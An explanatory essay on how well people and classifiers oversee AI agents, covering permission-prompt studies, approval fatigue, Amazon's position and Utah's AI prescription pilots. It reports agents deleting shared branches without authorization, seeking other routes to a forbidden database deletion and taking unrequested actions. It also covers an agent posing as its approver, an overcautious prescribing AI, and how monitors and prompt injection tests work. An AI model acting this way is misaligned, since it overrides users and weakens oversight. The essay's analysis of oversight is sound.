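Unlike Meta's reviewers, who read conversations that had already ended, people answering permission prompts decide before the agent acts, usually while busy with other work. A developer who has told a coding agent to fix a failing test might get requests to read a log file, run the tests and install a package. If the next command would delete a database, the request appears in the same kind of box with the same button.

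### One dangerous command per session

Before making automatic checks the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared them with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

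The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

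| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That recall is about half a percentage point higher than the classifier's alone and 76 points higher than the person's alone.

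People caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If their catches had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6%, or about 16, which suggests that some commands were hard for both. If all the commands were different, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same few, one or two commands could account for the gap.

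People added so little mainly because they caught so few dangerous commands of any kind. Shared blind spots were a small part of the problem, since even 16 independent catches would have raised the total only to 90.5%. A reviewer who caught 60% of dangerous commands, independently of the classifier, would have stopped about 70 of the 116.

The experiment has no false alarm rate for either side. Claude Code users reject 3% of ordinary permission prompts, and if dangerous commands are rare, most of those rejections are of harmless commands. Using 3% as a rough false alarm rate gives the testers a net detection rate of about 0.11 overall and 0.02 after 50 prompts, barely better than chance. These figures are only an indication, because the Claude Code users and the testers are different groups of people.

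### What the testers had to lose

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, so the details of the comparison matter. The testers worked in a disposable environment, not on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk has a strong reason to read a command that mentions it. Some testers may have recognized a command as dangerous and approved it anyway because nothing there was worth protecting. The 13.6% figure doesn't distinguish any such testers from those who never noticed the danger.

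Other features of the study probably helped people stop the command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, the command was clearly dangerous, and on average they had answered fewer prompts than a heavy user would. For someone who answers hundreds of prompts a day, 5% may be a better estimate than 13.6%.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it assigned the position of the dangerous command at random, and someone who approves everything quickly will get through more prompts than someone who reads each one.

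People can do much better on a different version of the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were unrequested, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones, a net detection rate of 0.54.

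Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants answered 18 prompts instead of dozens, more than a third of the actions were ones they might refuse, and each prompt described the action in plain language. Many of the "errors" were also mild. In this group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that action, the participants blocked 68% of the errors.

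The participants who checked carefully spent an average of 142 seconds on their 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. A developer who gave the same attention to 100 prompts a day would spend about 13 minutes on them, plus the time needed to return to the interrupted work.

### The classifier's own mistakes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, reports a worse result for the classifier. The company collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorized. In one incident from its records, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared copy of a project. The classifier let through 17% of the 52 actions, or about nine. With so few cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

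In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) may not want the agent to overwrite the history that colleagues are working from. Unlike an outside checker, the user can resolve that ambiguity immediately. The 1,053 testers had little chance to show this advantage, because people can recognize a clearly dangerous command without knowing what the user meant.

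Anthropic accepts that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression". The size of the regression is uncertain because the post gives no human catch rate to compare with the classifier's 83%. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people are known to have caught some of the dangers in the set.

The classifier first uses a fast filter to flag actions that look suspicious, then a slower check that reasons about the flagged actions. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

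| Checker | Dangerous actions missed (of 52) | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

The fast filter alone has a slightly better net detection rate than the two stages together, 0.85 against 0.83. But it would block 850 of every 10,000 harmless actions, while the two stages would block 40. When almost every action is harmless, a company may reasonably accept more misses to avoid that many interruptions. A false block also does less harm than a false rejection of finished work, because the agent usually finds another way to proceed.

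Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include at least one block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one false block if the blocks were independent, so false alarms could account for most of Gusto's figure.

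### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

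These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show which arrangement led to more harm overall. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions are flagged and 63 of those contain serious harm, while 3,000 of 100,000 automatic sessions are flagged and 72 do. The share is lower for automatic sessions (2.4% versus 6.3%), but more of them contain serious harm. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Finally, a model graded the sessions, so neither figure would include harm that both it and the classifier fail to recognize.

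Anthropic writes that the classifier matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, but only the tester study and the flagged sessions compared the classifier with people. Anthropic's other evidence comes from attacks designed to defeat the classifier. The safety organization Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

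A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running with the classifier. But only 0.09% succeeded, on average, against Anthropic's latest models running with no permission checks, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

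### Why people reject more plans than commands

Users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this gap as a sign that people examine plans but approve commands without examining them. That is probably part of the explanation, but a large gap could appear even if people paid equal attention to both.

A plan contains many decisions, and one bad decision is enough for a user to reject it. If users object to 3% of decisions, and the objections are independent, they will reject about 39% of plans with 16 decisions (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for a different approach, and the work then continues, whereas refusing a command can leave the agent stuck.

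Users are also well placed to answer the questions that plans raise. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents what made them step in. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan shows users such misunderstandings in ordinary language before any work starts.

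The text of a command can leave out what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt had given the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains. Reading the request more slowly would not reveal the danger. If the prompt listed the files about to change, a careful reader could check them.

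In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In Claude Code, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule by June 2026 that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off. Many of the broader rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. The 3% rejection rate therefore covers only the requests that people chose to see.

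Reviewing code closely does not seem to make developers more careful about commands. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. An action can do damage that never appears in the code, such as copying a password to an outside server, but only 20% of the developers kept or audited logs of what their agents did.

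Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who had not (43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could otherwise have explained it, since people who use agents more hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to sensitive files without looking. The survey is self-reported, and an action approved without close review may still have been harmless.

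### Fatigue, bias and lost skill

Developers may approve a command that deletes a database for different reasons. One may have approval fatigue and have stopped reading the prompts an hour earlier. This fatigue should get worse as prompts accumulate and improve after a rest. Another may read the command and feel uneasy but approve it because the agent has been right all day. This is automation bias, which can affect someone who is fully alert. A third may read the command but not understand it, perhaps because the agent has been writing such commands for the past year.

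Anthropic's study can't separate these causes, but it suggests that fatigue is not the main one. Testers who had answered few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Even if a break restored every tired tester to that rate, people would catch about one dangerous command in six.

The concern about lost skill is much older than language models. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, the more an automated system does, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is happening, so they are least prepared when they need to take over.

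Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing is happening to people who oversee AI agents. They cite research on declining critical thinking and on experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes the tests. Much of this evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and some is self-reported. A single session with a coding agent, as in Anthropic's study, is too short to measure lost skill.

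Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could make agents worse. AI developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the system did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals could reward agents for confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. They present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

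To reduce fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, rotating between tasks, and grouping related actions so that a person reviews them together. For automation bias, they suggest having people record their own view first and asking them at important moments what assumption an approval rests on. To preserve skill, they suggest that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers said they already work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

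Besides planting errors, organizations could track how long reviews take. If review times fall while approval rates stay the same, that would suggest people have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge employees' performance. They also cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

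Their paper draws on earlier research and contains no new tests, but other studies come close to testing a few of the proposals. Anthropic's experiment shows that a planted command can reveal how poorly a group of reviewers is doing. A single planted command would be a poor test of one person, because a reviewer who catches 60% of dangerous commands would still miss it 40% of the time.

Yan's study tested two ways of reducing the number of prompts. In one, a model reviewed each action first and the software asked the participant only about those the model flagged as questionable, which cut the prompts from 18 to 10. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, along with three necessary ones. Participants then blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than when they were asked about every action, and mistakenly approved the rest. If the software had blocked all ten flagged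 actions, it would have stopped all seven unrequested ones, but also the three necessary ones.

In the other arrangement, participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They could allow each kind of action, forbid it or decide each time. This arrangement blocked only 39.6% of the unrequested actions. Participants chose to decide each time for 114 of their 140 rules, and when prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan did not test that explanation. Yan assigned some later participants only to this group, so the comparison is not fully random. With only 18 actions, the study could not show whether fewer prompts would reduce fatigue over a working day.

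*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides a closer test of the proposal that people should record their own judgement first. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on their own, rating ten qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. In the instructions, the researchers warned that the AI could be wrong but did not reveal that they had altered some of its scores by at least two points out of five.

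The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores, a net detection rate of 0.34. They caught larger errors more often, from 29% of those two points off to 55% of those four points off. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, but checking the AI was their whole task, they had been warned, and errors were common.

The experts changed their own scores in only 21% of cases after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad score without changing their own. But an expert whose own score was sound should keep it after seeing a bad one from the AI. After a planted error, only about 11 of 312 ratings moved towards it, which is 17% of the changes. Scoring first may therefore have protected these experts from bad advice, although no group saw the AI's scores first for comparison.

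The same reluctance could make people ignore good advice. In a video about cell division, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase. The AI system caught the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation. One of them said they didn't know enough biology to judge. Dong and colleagues found up to 16 cases in which the AI may have noticed something that the experts as a group had missed. The average error in the experts' scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores, but some of that could come from scoring the same videos twice. One researcher set the correct scores after reading the AI's comments, which also favours the AI.

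### Amazon's case against routine approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, has reached a similar conclusion to Anthropic's. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing…*, he told The Register that people repeatedly asked to approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then "an okay job", and soon a poor one. He compared them to emergency room nurses, who answer every alarm on their first day but eventually miss a real emergency after weeks of false alarms.

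Brandwine calls this the normalization of deviance, meaning that people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes normal practice. The explanation fits the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study. Brandwine's evidence, as reported, is experience and analogy, and includes no figures on how often Amazon's reviewers missed something.

He would instead hold a person responsible for the whole process without having them approve each step. Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs show when an agent acted on an employee's behalf, and whoever deployed the agent is responsible for any damage. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and further limits depend on the task. The protection depends largely on these limits, because holding someone responsible doesn't restore a deleted database.

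Brandwine described agents trying to get around the limits, for example by looking for another way to delete a database after being told they may not. He said it worked much better to explain that the deletion would disrupt a live service, but he called none of these measures foolproof. *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up* (Knight, 2026) reports that Amazon is also promoting mathematical proofs as a check on how agents behave. A proof can show that software obeys a written rule, but someone still has to decide whether the rule covers everything that matters.

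The Next Web describes differing positions at Google, Microsoft and IBM, although it says all three agree with Amazon. A Google Cloud executive spoke of AI-led cyber defence overseen by people. Microsoft's chief executive argued for AI systems that learn from a company's work, instead of a human checkpoint at every step. IBM called for human accountability at every stage of development and warned that merely putting a person in the loop can become "liability laundering". That warning concerns who takes the blame more than how many errors people catch.

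On its security blog, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, still recommends that a person approve code changes before they reach production. This is consistent with Brandwine's objection to repeated approvals, because proposed changes arrive less often than permission prompts and give the reviewer more to examine.

Other security specialists, though not replying directly to Amazon, put more emphasis on which approvals to keep. *Black Hat* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, recommends using AI for frequent, reversible tasks and requiring human approval for anything that could disrupt operations or cause irreversible damage. Tony Garcia, who runs technology and security at the financial company Infineo, makes the same distinction in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*. Garcia considers overwhelmed reviewers a bigger threat than agents that deliberately manipulate them,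 and is building agents to select which of other agents' work a person should see.

Garcia also warns that an agent able to create accounts could pose as the human approver, a problem that better attention would not solve. A security key or thumbprint could confirm that a real person is present. Sarginson (2026), in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, likewise argues that human authorization must be verifiable. Even with a thumbprint, the person may have approved the command without reading it.

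Asking people to approve only irreversible actions would reduce the number of prompts and probably some of the fatigue. That may not be enough, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The people who approve these actions may also need more time, a plain description of the effects, and responsibility for the system at risk. For some actions, Anthropic has removed the approval button. Its classifier never allows an agent to send secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to send them has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. This makes it harder to approve such an action by reflex, though Anthropic has not published a test of whether people then make better decisions.

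## Prescriptions in Utah: what review costs and when it can be reduced

Organizations that start by checking everything an AI agent does usually want to check less once it has done well for a while. Two trials in Utah, in which an AI system decides whether a patient gets a prescription, include a plan for that reduction from the start. A physician approves every prescription at first, then reviews less as the system handles more patients.

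According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those restrictions and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Each waiver is a temporary contract between a company, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that licenses doctors.

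### Two pilots with three stages of review

Nolla Health's pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, covers mild to moderate acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay $4.99, answer health questions and upload photographs of their face in different lighting. The AI system analyses the images and chooses a treatment. It can prescribe only topical treatments, and anything else goes to a clinician. Patients check in weekly, and those who aren't improving also go to a clinician.

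Doctronic's pilot is older and covers prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the terms. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label, and the system compares the photo with a national prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't change the dose, start a new drug or renew controlled substances.

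| Physician's role | Nolla (acne) | Doctronic (renewals) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before issue | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Reviews each decision afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| Reviews a sample | Weekly | 5% to 10% each month |

The figures for Nolla come from *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the second stage would cover about 500 more patients, up to roughly the 600th.

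In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla agreed that its terms of service would not limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. The agreement lasts 12 months and is not a state endorsement.

### Early results from the renewal pilot

About three months after Doctronic's tool went live, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When the AI and the supervising clinician disagreed, Doctronic used a published scale to rate the risk to the patient, and it rated no case above "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to abuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the state thinks typical users are unlikely to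 be harmed. The state did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that state officials prepared for the medical licensing board, also reports that clinicians agreed with the AI's recommendations as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but the slides give no percentages. Because the physicians were approving the AI's recommendations, they probably saw them before deciding, which may have inflated the agreement.

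The slides also describe the system as generally overcautious, "which is good". Overcaution is safer than too little caution, but every renewal it needlessly sends to a physician uses up some of the time the pilot was meant to save. The state has since removed one drug from the list and begun an independent evaluation.

All of this evidence comes from the pilot's first stage. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request in November 2026. The pilot therefore can't yet show how well the AI does when a prescription goes out before anyone has read it.

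### What the doctors object to

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter recommending that the state immediately suspend Doctronic's pilot. They argued that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, had objected more broadly in Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever clinical decisions lack appropriate physician oversight.

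The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot already met the usual standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. It also cites monthly reports, automatic referral of complicated cases and the state's power to cancel the agreement.

This is a good answer for the first stage, but the board's letter was about an AI that would authorize renewals independently, as the later stages would allow. For those stages, the state says Doctronic must first show consistent safety. Arithmetic can partly answer whether 250 patients are enough to show that.

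Doctors also worry about particular drugs. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that a patient's blood tests might show that the medicine needs adjusting. Researchers quoted in Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* have similar concerns about drugs whose doses change often and patients whose condition can change quickly. Doctronic's list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors set by blood test.

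A second reviewer may not solve this problem. Suppose a patient wrongly reports that a recent thyroid test was normal. A Doctronic physician who reads only the patient's answers will make the same mistake as the AI. The patient's own doctor, who has the result, would catch the error, and so might an AI with access to the same record. Utah has since strengthened the pilot's requirements on health records and continuity of care, which may help such patients more than another reviewer would.

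Doctronic's main reply is that delay also does harm. In a post quoted by Medical Economics (2026), the company argues that someone who has taken the same blood pressure medicine for two years may need little clinical judgement but can run out of tablets while waiting for approval. This is reasonable for stable patients on simple drugs. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz went much further, telling IT Brief UK that the system would be "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but the pilot's reported results are far from supporting that claim.

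### What a clean record proves

Suppose physicians review n prescriptions and find no errors. If the AI's true error rate is p and the reviewers catch every error, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty. For a reasonably large n, this works out as

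upper limit ≈ 3 / n

Reviewers who miss some errors will see a clean record more often. If they catch a share r of the errors, then

upper limit ≈ 3 / (n × r)

| Prescriptions with no error found | Reviewers catch every error | Reviewers catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 6% |
| 250 (Doctronic's first stage) | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% | 1.2% |
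| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two stages) | 0.24% | 0.48% |

If the physicians catch only half the errors, a clean first stage at Nolla would therefore be consistent with an error rate of 6%. At that rate, the next 10,000 prescriptions would include 600 bad ones. The true rate could be far lower, but an AI that gets 1% of prescriptions wrong would still have a 61% chance of getting through the first 100 patients without the physicians finding an error.

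The record is still useful if reviewers find an error. With one error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two it becomes about 6.3. If perfect reviewers found one error in 500 prescriptions, the limit would be just under 1%.

Showing that a disastrous error happens in fewer than one in 10,000 prescriptions would take about 30,000 cases with no errors found if reviewers caught every error, and 60,000 if they caught half. The early stages of both pilots are far too small for that, so protection against such rare errors has to come mostly from limits on what the AI may prescribe.

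Fadul told KSL that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If perfect reviewers had found no errors in 10,000 cases, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.03%. But Fadul didn't say how many errors the tests found, and cases prepared for a test may be easier than real cases with bad lighting and incomplete histories.

The formula also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Doctronic's proposal includes regular updates and training on clinical outcomes, so the system that treats later patients may differ from the one physicians checked at the start. After a major update, an organization should treat the old record as weaker evidence and return to closer review for a while.

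An average can also hide a problem with one drug. The signed agreement requires review of only 250 patients in total, and Doctronic's list contains more than 170 drugs, so there would be fewer than one and a half patients per drug on average. Many drugs might not come up at all. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a stricter rule, in which physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and Oskowitz described the same rule to IT Brief UK. The list has at least nine classes, so that rule would require at least 2,250 reviews before the AI could act alone in every class.

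Reviewing prescriptions after they are issued has one advantage as a test, because it could reveal errors that nobody would have spotted in the original photographs. Nolla's patients check in each week, so a physician who looks back may be able to see that a cream caused a rash, though too late to prevent it.

### When a check pays for itself

Reviewing an item is worthwhile when the harm it prevents, on average, exceeds what the review costs:

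p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F

Here p is the AI's error rate, r is the reviewer's recall, and L is the loss avoided each time the reviewer catches an error. The cost of the reviewer's time is c, the false alarm rate is f, and the cost of each false alarm is F.

In an example with invented numbers, a physician costs $180 an hour and spends two minutes on each prescription, which comes to $6. The physician catches 80% of errors and wrongly stops 5% of good prescriptions, at $20 each, which adds about $1. Review therefore costs about $7 per prescription. The next table compares this with the average loss avoided when a typical error costs $500 (perhaps for a bad rash and an extra appointment) and when it costs $50,000 (for a hospital stay).

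| AI's error rate | Loss avoided per check, $500 errors | Loss avoided per check, $50,000 errors | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20.00 | $2,000 | $7 |
| 1% | $4.00 | $400 | $7 |
| 0.1% | $0.40 | $40 | $7 |
| 0.01% | $0.04 | $4 | $7 |

For the $500 errors, checking every prescription costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 1.75%. There are fewer errors to find, but the cost of checking stays the same because the physician still has to read every prescription. For the $50,000 errors, checking every prescription still saves money at one error in a thousand, but not below about one in 5,700.

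These thresholds depend heavily on the reviewer's recall. If recall were only 13.6%, as it was for the testers who answered Anthropic's permission prompts, checking for errors that cost $500 each would save money only if the AI got more than about 10% of prescriptions wrong. Recall may also fall as errors become rare and reviewers become less attentive, which would make reviewing every prescription even less cost-effective.

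If waiting for approval costs the average patient $5, the cost of each check rises to $12 and the threshold for $500 errors rises to 3%. Reviewing prescriptions after they are issued avoids the wait but prevents less harm. If it prevents only half the loss, the threshold is about 3.5%.

### How many clean cases are enough

The break-even rule and the formula for a clean record can be combined. Let K be the total cost of a check, $7 in the example. Review stops paying when the error rate is below K / (r × L), and a clean record shows with 95% confidence that it is below 3 / (n × r). Setting the two equal gives the number of clean cases an organization needs before it can stop checking everything:

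n ≈ 3 × L / K

Recall cancels out of the equation because a clean record from a reviewer who misses many errors is weaker evidence, but that reviewer's checks are also worth less. With these numbers, about 214 clean cases would justify ending advance approval if a typical error costs $500, and about 21,400 would if it costs $50,000. A clean record on Nolla's first 100 patients would be enough if a typical error costs less than about $230, and 500 patients would be enough up to about $1,170.

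This result shows when a particular reviewer's checks are no longer worth their cost. It doesn't show that the AI is safe. If the reviewer is poor, the right response may be to find a better one. The formula also ignores what an organization learns from each review, which can be worth a lot in a new pilot because finding one mistake may lead to a fix that helps every later patient.

The person who pays for review is often not the one harmed by an error. In the example, one check costs more than Nolla's $4.99 monthly subscription or the $4 that Dinsmore reports patients pay for a Doctronic renewal. Both companies therefore have a strong reason to reduce review, although it is the patient who gets a rash when an error is missed. Liability partly corrects this by making companies pay for the harm their prescriptions cause, at least when patients discover the cause and bring a claim.

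### Where to spend limited attention

An organization that stops checking everything has to choose what to check. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 prescriptions, and 20 of them are wrong. A physician who catches 80% of the errors in the prescriptions they read has time to read 100.

A random sample of 100 would contain two errors on average, and the physician would catch one or two. Random sampling is a poor way to find mistakes, but it works well for estimating how common they are because every prescription has the same chance of selection. The estimate's accuracy depends mainly on how many prescriptions the physician reads, and much less on what share of the total they are. A 10% sample of 50 prescriptions, for example, is only five cases, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

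Problems also take longer to find when only a small sample is checked. Suppose an AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, a physician checks ten of them, and a faulty update raises the error rate to 5%. If the physician catches half the errors in the prescriptions they check, they have only a 22% chance of finding one in a given week. Finding the first error would take about four and a half weeks on average, and by then about 45 patients would have received a bad prescription.

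With risk tiers, the physician reviews the cases where errors are most likely or most harmful. If the riskiest 100 prescriptions contained 12 of the 20 errors, the physician would catch nine or ten. Both pilots already use a simple version of this by excluding some drugs from the AI. The weakness is that somebody has to know which cases are risky. If the AI often mistakes another skin condition for mild acne, those patients will land in the low-risk group and nobody will review their prescriptions.

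Doctronic's AI must escalate a case to a person when it finds conflicting information or signs of a complication, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time. Pharmacists see a label showing that an AI renewed the prescription. Because a pharmacist may know about other medicines the patient takes, their review could be a more independent check than a second look at the same interview.

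But escalation misses errors in outputs that nobody doubts. Escalating disagreements between a person and a model, as Meta does, would catch some of these, but a person would have to judge every case first. Nolla's weekly check-ins should reveal patients whose skin gets worse and who report it, but they may miss patients who give up and cancel their subscriptions.

The last option is to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Nolla's limit to skin treatments has a similar effect, because it leaves oral drugs such as isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects, to clinicians. Requiring approval only for these actions protects against some of the worst outcomes with very little reviewing time, but it misses small errors that affect many people and harm from doing nothing. The patient can easily stop using a cream, but if the spot on their cheek is a skin cancer, they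 can't get back the months spent treating it as acne.

Combining these methods would usually work better than using any one alone. In the example, the physician might read the 80 riskiest prescriptions and a random 20 from the rest. Those 20 would rarely contain an error, but if the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions every week, the random checks would add up to 500 cases in 25 weeks, enough for a reasonable estimate of what the risk tiers were missing. Random checks can also test an escalation rule, since the only way to find errors the AI failed to escalate is to look at some of the cases it kept.

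Doctronic also plans to have a language model review every patient interaction. This review costs little and isn't affected by fatigue, but the model may miss the same errors as the AI that handled the request. The review's value is uncertain until physicians have read a random sample of the cases the model passed.

### How much review people can do

The pilots exist partly because Utah is short of doctors. All but five of its counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal. A physician who spent two minutes on each renewal would need about 333 hours to read 10,000 of them, but only about 17 hours to read 5% of them.

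Escalated cases can use up that saving because they tend to be harder. If an overcautious AI passes 20% of the 10,000 renewals to a physician and each takes ten minutes, those 2,000 cases will also take about 333 hours. An organization that wants to save reviewers' time should track how many escalations were unnecessary, as well as how many errors went uncaught.

The regulators have limited capacity too. State officials told the medical board that they had about 40 new pilot proposals to evaluate, and asked for its help. Each pilot that goes ahead will produce monthly reports that somebody has to read. Zach Boyd, who directs the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, told KSL that Nolla's reports include the number of patients served and any outcomes the company has observed.

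### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article does not require anyone to approve each output, except that two people must confirm certain biometric identifications.

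Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Utah is considering a much more specific standard. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language that the state published on November 24, 2026. "Meaningful review" would mean that a licensed provider evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches them, and has the authority to change or reject it. Five practices would not count:

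- reading some of the outputs instead of all of them
- reading an output once the patient already has it
- verifying nothing more than that the software worked or the paperwork is filled in
- treating a clinician's silence as approval
- relying on a clinician who is overloaded, rushed or poorly informed about the case

By this definition, the second and third stages of both pilots involve no meaningful review. They could still go ahead, because the draft would allow an AI covered by a temporary agreement with the state to act before a clinician's review. The draft would still allow sampling as a way to monitor an AI, but would prevent a company from describing a sampled system as one that physicians review.

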